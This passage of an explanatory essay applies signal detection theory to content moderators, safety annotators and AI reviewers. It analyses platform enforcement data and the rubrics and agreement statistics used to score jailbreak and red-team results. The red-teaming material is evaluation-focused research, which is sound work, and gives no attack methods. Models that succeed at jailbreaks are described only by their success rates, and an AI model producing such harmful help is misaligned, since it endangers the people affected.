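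People continued to respond to warnings even when the warnings had no relation to the state of the machine. So they seem to treat aids as more alike in quality than they are, giving good ones too little weight and bad ones too much.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) varied the sensitivity of both the person and the aid under stated payoffs. Sixty students judged whether each rectangle came from a group of short, intact items or long, defective ones, while a red or green square showed the aid's verdict. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. With these values, the optimal unaided β was 1.

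Half of the students worked with widely overlapping groups of rectangles, which limited their d′ to 1, and the other half with groups that allowed a d′ of 2.3. Every student completed 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, and received feedback after each trial. The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice.

| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Optimal gap between criteria | Observed gap | Best combined d′ | Observed combined d′ |
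|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The largest shortfall came from students with poor evidence and a strong aid. Their d′ with the aid was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the aid's red or green square.

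Converting the gaps into odds allows a version of the signal-strength test. With the strong aid, the odds of a defect were about 45 times higher after a red square than after a green one. Students with a d′ of 2.3 behaved as if the odds were about 13 times higher, and those with a d′ of 1 as if they were only 7 times higher. With the weak aid, the odds were 5 times higher, and students behaved as if they were 5 times higher with a d′ of 2.3 and 3 times higher with a d′ of 1. People who maximised expected value would have given each aid the same weight however good their own evidence was. These figures are rough because they come from rounded group averages, but they fit the earlier finding that people make too little allowance for weak evidence.

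Douer and Meyer think the weaker students overestimated their own ability. But both groups noticed which aid was better, rating the strong one 5.4 out of 7 and the weak one 3.9. The weaker students rated their own ability at 4.5, lower than the other group rated theirs. Some may have known that the strong aid was more reliable than they were but still been reluctant to disregard what they saw, like Kantner and colleagues' students on their imaginary patrols.

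### When a reviewer or an aid makes the result worse

People who trust a weak aid too much can perform worse than they would alone. If they trust a strong aid too little, they can perform worse than the aid would alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that both risks are greatest when the person and the aid differ widely in sensitivity. In that case, only a narrow range of trust produces any benefit.

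AI companies often have people review only the items that a classifier has flagged, and these reviewers may mistakenly keep the criterion they would use without the classifier. In the worked example, a flagged item has a 14% chance of being harmful, and the reviewer should use a c of −0.59. The combined system then catches 76% of all harmful items at a total cost of about 1,310 units. If the reviewer keeps the unaided criterion of 0.45, they will reject many correct flags, and the system will catch only 57% of harmful items. The cost rises to about 1,800 units, slightly more than if the company acted on every flag without human review.

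A stricter human check may still be worthwhile if acting on a flag seriously harms a user. But false alarms then do more harm than in the example, and the classifier's own cut-off may need to change too.

That cut-off also affects how much the reviewer has left to decide. Douer and Meyer use the term "responsibility" for the share of the uncertainty in a person's decisions that remains once someone knows the aid's output. In theory, a student with a d′ of 1 and the strong aid should have a responsibility of 12%, but the measured average was 46%. If the aid keeps its d′ of 2.3 but catches 99.6% of defects by also flagging 65% of intact items, the theoretical figure rises to 73%. A safety classifier that flags almost everything suspicious likewise leaves most of the judgment to the reviewer, even if its d′ is high.

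European law concentrates on one of these errors, over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. This tendency, called automation bias, is the only psychological bias the Act names. The experiments above suggest that people can also rely too little on a good system. A general warning against over-reliance could make under-reliance worse, unless it also included how often the system is right.

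Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish the correct outcome. A reviewer who agrees with 95% of a classifier's flags may be following it blindly, or may be judging each flag correctly because the classifier is very accurate. To find out, an employer would need to include some flags already known to be right or wrong among the reviewer's items.

### AI models as reviewers

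Companies also use language models to check the outputs of other models. Two studies from 2026 measured how these AI reviewers respond to explanations and stated costs. Because the studies did not test people, they provide no evidence about human thresholds. They are useful mainly for showing what an experiment with people should control.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or violated one, and customer reviews that exposed the violation were always visible. The researchers varied the procedural trace, a written account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken, from no trace to a detailed list in which the violated requirement was falsely described as verified. They analysed 4,551 judgments on 19 tasks, which were repeated under different conditions.

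The models caught at least 99% of errors on average at every level of detail. Longer traces mainly led some models to reject correct recommendations more often. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 37% to 58%, while the rates for two Anthropic models changed much less. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced false rejections, although Qwen's rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the traces became more detailed.

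Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in criterion (c) with little change in sensitivity (d′). That fits Gemma, whose c fell from −0.61 to −1.29 while its d′, calculated from the reported rates and criteria, stayed at around 2. The interpretation is doubtful for Qwen, whose reported c fell from −1.29 to −2.05, because those values and the false-rejection rates imply that its d′ also fell, from about 2.2 to below 0.7. Because nearly all errors were caught throughout, the data are not enough to determine how much of the change was in the criterion. An experiment on human reviewers would need harder items to avoid the same problem.

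How much the extra rejections matter depends on how common errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half of the items contain errors, a detailed trace is worth its false alarms only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of items contained errors and the rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than 700 times as bad.

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers to estimate the probability that a software patch would fail its tests and to accept or reject it. They used 720 patches, half of which failed. Some prompts stated that accepting a failing patch was as bad as rejecting a good one. Others stated that it was ten times as bad and gave the matching threshold for rejection, a failure probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

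The stated cost should change the decision but not the probability, because the patch is the same. Yet the reported probabilities differed between the two prompts by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, with some rising and others falling. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. For three of the four reviewers, the change was clearly larger than when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, but for the fourth this was uncertain.

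Under the tenfold penalty, the reviewers also did worse than if they had rejected every patch. They lost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, while rejecting everything would have lost 1. Kudum and colleagues then applied the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities that the same reviewers had given under equal penalties. This reduced the losses to between 1.0 and 1.1, much better than the reviewers' own decisions but no better than rejecting everything.

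A human reviewer might judge an output to be more dangerous after hearing that missing a harmful output has serious consequences. In an experiment, this change in how the reviewer assesses the evidence would look like a change of criterion. Researchers could check for it by asking for probabilities of harm in a separate session, without mentioning those consequences.

### The missing direct test

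No published experiment appears to have tested content moderators or red-team reviewers while varying signal strength under stated payoffs. Douer and Meyer come closest, but their participants were students judging rectangles, and sensitivity varied between groups. Under their payoffs, the best criterion (c) for someone working without an aid was zero at every level of sensitivity, so they could not test whether people without an aid adjust to weak evidence.

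A direct test could use pairs of AI outputs that differ only in one passage, which is harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Independent experts would confirm which version is harmful. Researchers would vary only how hard the passage is to notice, using a pilot study to choose three levels of difficulty at which typical reviewers have a d′ of about 1, 2 and 3.

Working moderators and red-team reviewers would judge each difficulty level in a separate block. The order of the blocks would vary, and no reviewer would see both versions of the same output. The researchers would tell reviewers each block's difficulty, that 20% of its items are harmful, and how many points they would lose for each type of error. Reviewers would lose twice as many points for a miss as for a false alarm in half of the blocks, and ten times as many in the others. Correct decisions would earn no points, so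 the penalties alone would set the relative weight of the two errors.

| d′ | Best c, misses 2 times as costly | Best false-alarm rate | Best c, misses 10 times as costly | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 12% | −0.92 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 9% | −0.46 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 4% | −0.31 | 12% |

The blocks with the higher cost ratio give the sharper test because the best c there rises as harm becomes clearer. Reviewers who kept their false alarm rate at 29% in those blocks would lower c as harm became clearer. Their implied cost ratio would be about 4 at the lowest sensitivity and 71 at the highest, instead of 10 at both.

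With 40 harmful and 160 harmless items in each block, the standard error of one reviewer's implied cost ratio would be a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. Averaging over 30 reviewers would reduce it to around 10%, not counting real differences between reviewers. The six blocks would contain 1,200 items and take ten hours at 30 seconds per item, so the researchers would have to spread them over several days.

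The researchers should withhold feedback on individual items until the end, to match ordinary review work. They could then repeat some blocks with a classifier whose hit and false-alarm rates they state in advance. The difference in reviewers' ln β between items the classifier flags and items it passes should be the same at every signal strength.

Paying reviewers for points would show whether they can follow a cost ratio they are given. They could apply quite a different ratio at work, and estimating it requires records of their decisions there.

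## Thresholds inferred from platform moderators' decisions

*Fairness On The Ground*, a paper by Facebook's researchers, sets out a way to estimate the cost ratio that moderators apply at work. The researchers wanted to check whether moderators treat posts from different groups of users alike. The paper explains the method with hypothetical cases and publishes no measured thresholds for Facebook's own moderators.

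### From two sets of labels to a cost ratio

The method starts by counting how often a moderator's decisions differ from the policy expert's labels on the same posts. For example, if 50 of 1,000 posts break the rule against bullying, a moderator might miss 15 of the 50 (30%) and wrongly flag 19 of the other 950 (2%).

The false-alarm rate gives the position of the cut. If 2% of the harmless curve lies above it, the cut, t, is 2.054 standard deviations above the peak of that curve. The miss rate then gives the position of the harmful curve. If 30% of it lies below the cut, its peak is 0.524 standard deviations above the cut, so d′ is 2.054 + 0.524, or about 2.58. The cost ratio that would make these decisions optimal is

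k = ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−t × d′ + d′²/2)

This is the earlier formula for the implied k, with the cut measured from the harmless peak instead of the midpoint. With a prevalence of 5%, the first factor is 19 and the second is 0.139, so k is about 2.6, and the moderators act as if a miss were 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. By the 1/(1 + k) rule, they flag a post once the chance that it is bullying exceeds 27%.

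The estimate is imprecise, even with a sample of 1,000 posts, because it depends on just 15 misses and 19 false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for k would be about 1.6 to 4.4. Comparing two groups of users, or two moderators, would take several thousand posts with expert labels.

### Why the researchers do not compare error rates

A simpler check would compare moderators' error rates across groups of users. The researchers reject it because error rates also depend on how often each group breaks the rules. For example, 5% of posts from group A might be bullying, compared with 1% from group B, even if moderators can recognise bullying equally well in both.

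| | Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 30% | 2% | 2.6 |
| Group B, same cost ratio | 1% | 55% | 0.35% | 2.6 |
| Group B, same error rates | 1% | 30% | 2% | 13.8 |

Moderators who apply the same cost ratio to both groups miss a much larger share of group B's bullying than of group A's. To equalise the error rates, they would have to treat a missed post from group B as about five times as serious as one from group A. A company might have reason to do that if, for example, bullying by group B more often led to physical harm. The researchers want policy writers to make such decisions, rather than have them follow from an unexamined statistical target.

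Their other objection is that easy posts, like the birthday greetings in the earlier example, distort error rates, and users can exploit this. If the company required equal miss rates across groups, a group could post a lot of blatant harassment, which moderators would catch. The group's miss rate would fall, and moderators would have to be more lenient with its other posts to bring the rate back up.

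The implied k is less sensitive to easy posts, but they still affect it. The table shows the effect of adding posts to the original 1,000, assuming that moderators judge every added post correctly.

| Added posts | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 obviously harmless | 30% | 1% | 2.9 |
| 9,000 obviously harmless | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50 obviously harmful | 15% | 2% | 2.0 |

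A tenfold drop in the false-alarm rate raises the implied k by only about a third, because the added posts also lower the prevalence, which partly offsets the increase. Flooding the platform with blatant harassment would backfire. It lowers the implied k, which makes moderators look too lenient towards the group, so a company that used this measure would ask them to flag more posts.

### Weak points in the estimate

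These shifts arise because two bell curves cannot describe a mixture of obvious and ambiguous posts. The researchers cite a more flexible model that lets the curves vary with features of each case, but it needs much more computation. They chose the simpler version so they could apply it to many labelling tasks.

A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the moderators may be rushing carelessly through posts from a particular group. This carelessness could increase both kinds of error and leave the implied k unchanged, so a check based on k alone would miss it. *Fairness On The Ground* suggests adding the value of the moderator's time to the model, as the drift-diffusion model does by treating a decision as the result of evidence building up over time.

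When harm is rare, a few errors in the expert's labels can substantially change the estimates. Suppose the expert wrongly labels 10 of the 950 harmless posts as bullying, and moderators flag these no more often than other harmless posts. The moderators' apparent miss rate then rises from 30% to 41%, and their implied k falls from 2.6 to 1.9. Ten mistakes in 1,000 labels would be a good record for an expert, and experts disagree more often than that on many kinds of harm.

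### Audits, time and instructions

Moderators' thresholds also depend on how their employer checks and organises the work. The Facebook researchers cite psychological evidence that people change their thresholds when given an incentive, and suggest nudging labelers who are too strict or too lenient.

An audit score can be an incentive of this kind. If an employer grades moderators on how often they agree with an auditor, a miss and a false alarm lower the score equally. In the bullying example, moderators could raise their score from 96.6% to 97.1% by requiring more evidence before flagging. Their false alarms would fall from 2% to 0.8%, but their misses would rise from 30% to 44%. Such a large change would gain them only half a percentage point, so the score might have little influence unless the employer set a pass mark between 96.6% and 97.1%.

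Time pressure affects moderators' decisions mainly by reducing their sensitivity. If hurried reading lowered d′ from 2.58 to 2, the best miss rate for moderators with a k of 2.6 would rise from 30% to 49%. An observer could easily mistake this for a more permissive attitude. Anonymous employees say that some of Meta's moderation teams have shrunk to a half or a third of their former size (Infobae, *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026). But we cannot tell from team sizes alone whether the remaining moderators spend less time on each post, because software may have taken over some of the work.

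Software also changes what reaches the moderators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to remove posts from review queues when the company is highly confident that they break no rule. If such a model removed 500 obviously harmless posts from the 1,000 in the example, prevalence in the queue would double to 10%. Each remaining post would be as likely to be harmful as before, so moderators should judge it the same way. But in the experiments on prevalence, people who received feedback flagged more readily when targets were common, and moderators might do the same with the remaining doubtful posts.

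Long exposure to harmful material could have a similar effect to a change of threshold. If months of violent posts made all posts seem milder, both curves would move down the scale of evidence. A moderator who kept the same threshold would then flag fewer posts, with the same d′ and a higher c. Decision records could show the change in c, but not whether it came from numbness or a deliberate decision to demand more evidence.

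The best public evidence that an employer can change what reviewers flag comes from Meta's measurements of its own platforms. Meta has people label samples of content to estimate how much rule-breaking content users see. This estimate, which Meta calls prevalence, differs from the share of harmful items in a moderator's queue. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

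The training may have taught reviewers to recognise violations they used to miss, or it may have led them to flag on weaker evidence. The published figures don't show which, because violations are so rare that three or four extra false alarms per 10,000 harmless items would be enough to produce the whole rise.

### Meta's retreat from over-enforcement

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content to make fewer mistakes. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the change a trade-off: "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta would focus its automated filters on illegal and severe violations and require much higher confidence before they removed anything. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user's report.

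Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It responded by turning off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, giving other classifiers additional signals, raising automated systems' thresholds, and in some cases requiring several layers of review before removal. Additional signals should improve sensitivity, whereas a higher threshold only reduces false alarms by increasing misses.

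Extra layers of review can raise the overall threshold for removal even if no moderator changes their own. Suppose that two moderators like those in the bullying example must both flag a post before Meta removes it, and that their errors are independent. After the first flag, a post has a 65% chance of being bullying. If the second moderator uses the same threshold as the first, that chance has to reach about 93% before Meta removes the post. Together the two moderators catch 49% of the bullying instead of 70%. An analyst who saw only the final removals would conclude that Meta's moderators care far more about avoiding false alarms than they do.

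Meta's later reports give these figures on mistakes and on violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Higher (no figure in the summary) |
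| Third quarter 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | Rate steady, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta reported a 75% fall in US mistakes, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the figure. If the figure counts mistaken removals, some of the fall must reflect fewer removals overall. For example, if the share of removals that were mistaken fell from 20% to 10%, Meta would also have to halve its removals to cut mistakes by 75%. This calculation is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States, while the later shares cover the world. Meta confirms that it acted on less content in many policy areas, and that users appealed less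 and had less content restored.

Raising the threshold alone would have increased misses. With the d′ of the bullying example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% raises the miss rate from 30% to 40%, and lowering it to 0.5% raises the miss rate to 50%. The implied k falls from 2.6 to 1.3 and then to 0.7, and a k below 1 means that a false alarm counts for more than a miss.

Yet Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in the first half of 2025. One possible reason is that the systems it turned off had caught little real harm. Another is that users see many violating posts before anyone removes them, in which case prevalence would be slow to reflect extra misses.

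Violent content is the main exception. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributes that quarter's rise to its effort to reduce mistakes, and it then revised its enforcement guidance to limit the damage. This is good evidence that the trade-off was real, since Meta had no reason to blame its own policy falsely. But the policy does not account for the whole increase since 2024. Meta attributes much of the rise in the third quarter of 2025 to changes in reviewer training, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to events in the world. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in the 2026 reports, which makes comparison with earlier years less reliable.

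### What precision leaves out

The shares of mistaken removals from late 2025 onwards come from precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta estimates it by having people check a sample of removed content, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may check the same item, with a third to break ties. If these checkers have the same training as the original moderators, they may share the moderators' tendency to flag too much or too little, which would make precision look higher than it is.

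Precision is also a poor guide to the threshold. In the bullying example, 35 of the 54 flags are correct, a precision of 65%, although moderators flag posts with as little as a 27% chance of being bullying. Meta samples only removed content, so misses do not affect its precision figure. Suppose two teams each face a prevalence of 5% and have a precision of 90%, but one catches 80% of harmful posts and the other 30%. The first team's implied k is about 0.9, so it treats the two errors as nearly equally bad. The second team's is 0.3, as if a false alarm were more than three times as bad as a miss.

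Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content users produced. This figure is small largely because nearly everything people post is harmless and easy to recognise as harmless, so it has the same weakness as the error rates that Facebook's researchers rejected in 2021.

None of these figures covers moderators' decisions alone. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines the company's count of wrongful removals to include those made by both automated systems and human reviewers. The 2025 change is therefore useful evidence about the enforcement system as a whole, but it does not show how far any moderator's threshold moved.

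### Reversals on appeal

Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also give evidence of moderation errors. The act lets users challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform itself and then before an independent dispute body. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed.

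People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so a reversal rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the users whose posts were removed by mistake appeal, and a tenth of the others do, the platform receives 140 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 50, or 36%, although only 10% of the removals were mistaken. Meta's precision of about 90% and a high reversal rate can therefore both be accurate.

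Reversal rates also vary widely between services. In Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed 46% of complaints, YouTube 10% and the online retailer SHEIN 94%. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies' moderators, because a dispute over a product listing has little in common with one over a threat. YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints. Many weak complaints would lower its reversal rate, regardless of how good the original decisions were.

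Independent bodies overturn a larger share of the decisions they review, but they review very few. The European Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and platforms lost 52% of those that closed. Maynard reports 7,770 decided disputes for all very large platforms in the second half of the year, of which 85.5% went against the platform.

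Platforms lose some of these disputes for reasons unrelated to whether the moderator was right. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions in its first report. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, these include cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. Appeals Centre Europe still does not receive the content it needs for an independent review in most cases about suspended accounts.

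The direction of the error can also be unclear. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that users can contest a platform's refusal to act on something they reported. An overturned decision may therefore have been a missed violation rather than a wrongful restriction. To learn about thresholds, researchers would need separate counts for the two kinds of dispute and would need to know how often users challenge each kind of error.

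Even a correct reversal is weak evidence that the first moderator used a bad threshold. In the bullying example, 35% of flags are wrong although the threshold is optimal for a k of 2.6. A moderator using that threshold will flag posts with a 40% chance of being bullying, and will be wrong about six in ten such posts. Many reversals may simply result from a low threshold that the company had good reason to choose.

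### Posts that nobody reviewed

All these records start with a post that a person or program selected. The DSA's public database has an entry for each decision to restrict a user's content or account, so it has none for posts that went unnoticed. The Facebook method is better because it includes posts that the moderator read and allowed, but its miss rate still covers only posts that reached a moderator. When Meta stopped searching for some less severe violations and began waiting for reports, the resulting misses were due to that policy, not to any moderator's threshold.

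For the same reason, the prevalence and the error rates must come from the same set of posts, so an outsider cannot fill in the formula with published numbers. Bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of what users saw on Facebook in early 2025. Combining 0.07% with the example's error rates would give an implied k of about 200, but the correct figure for moderators whose queue is 5% bullying is 2.6.

With a suitable set, the company could estimate which k fits its moderators' decisions. This would not show that they weigh harms and benefits, because any threshold is optimal for some k. To apply the signal-strength test to its records, the company could compare the same moderator's decisions on short insults and on long threads containing an equally serious insult. It would need expert labels on several thousand posts of each kind, including many that the moderator did not flag.

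## How red-team reviewers and safety annotators decide what counts as harmful

Red-team reviewers judge what a model produced when someone was trying to make it misbehave, unlike moderators, who judge whatever users post. Several reviewers often rate the same output, so researchers can compare their ratings with one another and with an expert's.

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, describe a red-teaming project at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts were text only and half included an image. Four models answered each prompt, producing 2,904 responses. Seventeen annotators rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them, and each response received about 16 ratings.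 The attack success rate, here the share of responses rated as harmful, ranged from about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62% for Pixtral 12B.

### Where rubrics put the line

A rubric serves the same purpose as a platform's written policy. Van Doren and Ford's rubric has five grades, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", with "mildly harmful" reserved for minor, negligible effects. Someone still has to choose which grades count as harmful. Van Doren and Ford do not state their choice in the paper's main text, although counting mildly harmful responses as harmful would raise every model's success rate.

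Other rubrics grade how much the attacker gained. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak, an attempt to get past a model's safeguards, as successful only if the response complies in practical terms and is relevant to the attacker's goal. If the prompt calls for deep technical detail, the response must also be specific enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses a dataset labelled "failed", "partially successful" and "successful", and counts partial success as success.

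*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) contains a rubric for an automated judge. The judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the response was. In doubtful cases, the judge should "err on the side of giving higher scores". This instruction affects the judge's threshold without changing the definition of harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces a version of the rubric with another rule, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains no specific, helpful information.

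Suppose someone asks how to make a poison and the model names the main ingredient but gives no quantities or steps. These rubrics would probably treat the answer as follows.

| Rubric | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Van Doren and Ford | Mildly or moderately harmful |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Not a successful jailbreak, because it is too vague |
| Mu | Partial success, counted as a success |
| StrongREJECT | Not a refusal, but a low score for specificity |

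Reviewers who agreed entirely about what the answer contained could therefore still report different results.

Appen also reused its ratings with a three-point scale. *Rewarding Responsible Restraint* (Bruccoleri, Ford and Van Doren, 2025) scores a harmful response 0, a mechanical refusal 0.5 and a refusal with ethical reasoning 1. The extra grade separates two kinds of harmless response, so the average is a poor measure of harm. A model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time scores 0.4 if all its refusals are mechanical and 0.8 if they all include ethical reasoning.

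### How often reviewers agree

In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 of these attacks, three other people read the transcript and rated how far the attacker had got the assistant to "say something bad". Fleiss's kappa for agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as yes and the rest as no, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attackers' ratings. Some disagreement may have come from reviewers' lack of expertise, since the researchers did not know whether reviewers could tell working bomb instructions from useless ones.

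The smaller of the two sets in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers chose 123 US raters to balance age, gender and ethnicity, then dropped 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations, and 33% of their ratings were "unsafe". An expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert's label was "unsafe" for 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd's was for 4%. These two figures should be closer if the expert and the crowd had the same threshold and made random errors.

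The rating form also affected the threshold, because a "yes" to any of its 16 safety questions marked the conversation as unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time would mark 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the effect would probably be smaller.

In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four annotators with experience of disability judged 525 responses, produced by giving 175 prompts to three models. Two annotators rated each response, and they disagreed on 143 (27%). Based on the published figures, there were about 277 harmful ratings, and in more than half of those cases the other annotator rated the response safe. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.31 and was lowest for responses that expressed pity.

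Agreement figures also depend on how common harm is. Two reviewers who give the same answer 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.80 if each flags half the items, but only 0.44 if each flags a tenth. Van Doren and Ford found strong agreement overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a similar measure) of about 0.80, but notably less on Claude's responses, most of which were harmless. They attribute the drop to Claude's many refusals and doubt that annotators disagreed more about harm.

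Reviewers can disagree more about non-violent crime than about harassment, even though harassment seems more a matter of opinion. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three people disagreed about intent in 43 of every 1,000 conversations on harassment and 301 of every 1,000 on non-violent crime. Three language models given detailed definitions disagreed on 38 and 84, respectively. Clearer definitions might settle many of the human disputes about crime, although the models may also agree because they share the same tendencies.

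### Telling a low threshold from poor discrimination

Agreement can be low because reviewers have different thresholds or because they make many mistakes. One way to tell which is to mix in items whose answers experts have already agreed on, often called a golden set. Suppose reviewers D and E grade such a set from 1 to 5, where grades of 3 and above count as flags, and each wrongly flags 31% of the harmless items.

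| Reviewer | Harmful and harmless items graded 3–5 | d′ | c | Harmful and harmless items graded 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 93% and 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 | 69% and 7% |
| E | 69% and 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 31% and 7% |

Reviewer D has a low threshold, which a researcher can correct for afterwards by counting only grades of 4 and 5 as harmful. With the same correction, reviewer E misses more than two thirds of the harmful items, and no other choice of grades would make up for E's poor ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones.

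But experts agree most readily on clear cases, so a golden set can inflate both reviewers' d′, as the birthday greetings did for reviewer A.

If nobody knows the right answers, researchers can compare reviewers with one another. Kim and colleagues' annotators each graded the same 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The annotators' median grades ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. With a cut-off at grade 3, the annotator with a median of 4 would flag at least half of the prompts, and the one with a median of 2 would flag at most about half. This is good evidence that the annotators used different thresholds. But category averages hide mistakes about single prompts. These grades were also for prompts, whereas the 27% disagreement concerned responses.

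Rater-effect models do the same comparison statistically. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one called the many-facet Rasch model on social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. For each question on the form, it predicts the odds that a rater chooses one grade over the grade just below it:

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to endorse, τ is the extra evidence needed for the higher grade, and α is the rater's severity. A severe rater is reluctant to give high grades and so flags less. If an average rater is equally likely to give either grade, a rater whose α is one unit higher gives the higher grade 27% of the time. Raters do not all have to see the same comments, as long as their sets overlap enough to connect them.

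The model has no term for how well a rater distinguishes more hateful content from less hateful content. If someone answers almost at random, the model predicts their answers poorly, so researchers have to check how well it fits each rater before they interpret α as a threshold. Even for a consistent rater, α combines how much evidence the rater requires before calling something hateful with the rater's own idea of what hatefulness is.

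Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to nine language models and found that all of them flagged more readily than the median person. But the language models were especially quick to call a comment hate speech and generally slower than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A single threshold per rater may therefore be too simple, and a human reviewer might likewise be quick to flag insults but slow to flag weapons advice. High agreement also did not guarantee a sound scale, since the language models agreed well on the question about violence but their use of its five grades did not follow the intended order.

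Van Doren and Ford use a related method, a statistical model that gives each annotator a separate baseline. This prevents one lenient annotator from making a particular AI model look safer. The baselines adjust for differences in annotators' thresholds but don't show whether any threshold is reasonable.

### What thresholds do to published results

Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are truly harmful and that two reviewers distinguish harmful from harmless outputs equally well, each with a d′ of 2. The first has a false-alarm rate of 1%, catches 37% of the harmful outputs and reports that 2.8% of all outputs are harmful. The second has a false-alarm rate of 16%, catches 84% of the harmful outputs and reports about 19%. The model looks almost seven times as dangerous in the second reviewer's report.

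Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If a is the true share of harmful outputs, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then on average

reported rate = H × a + F × (1 − a)

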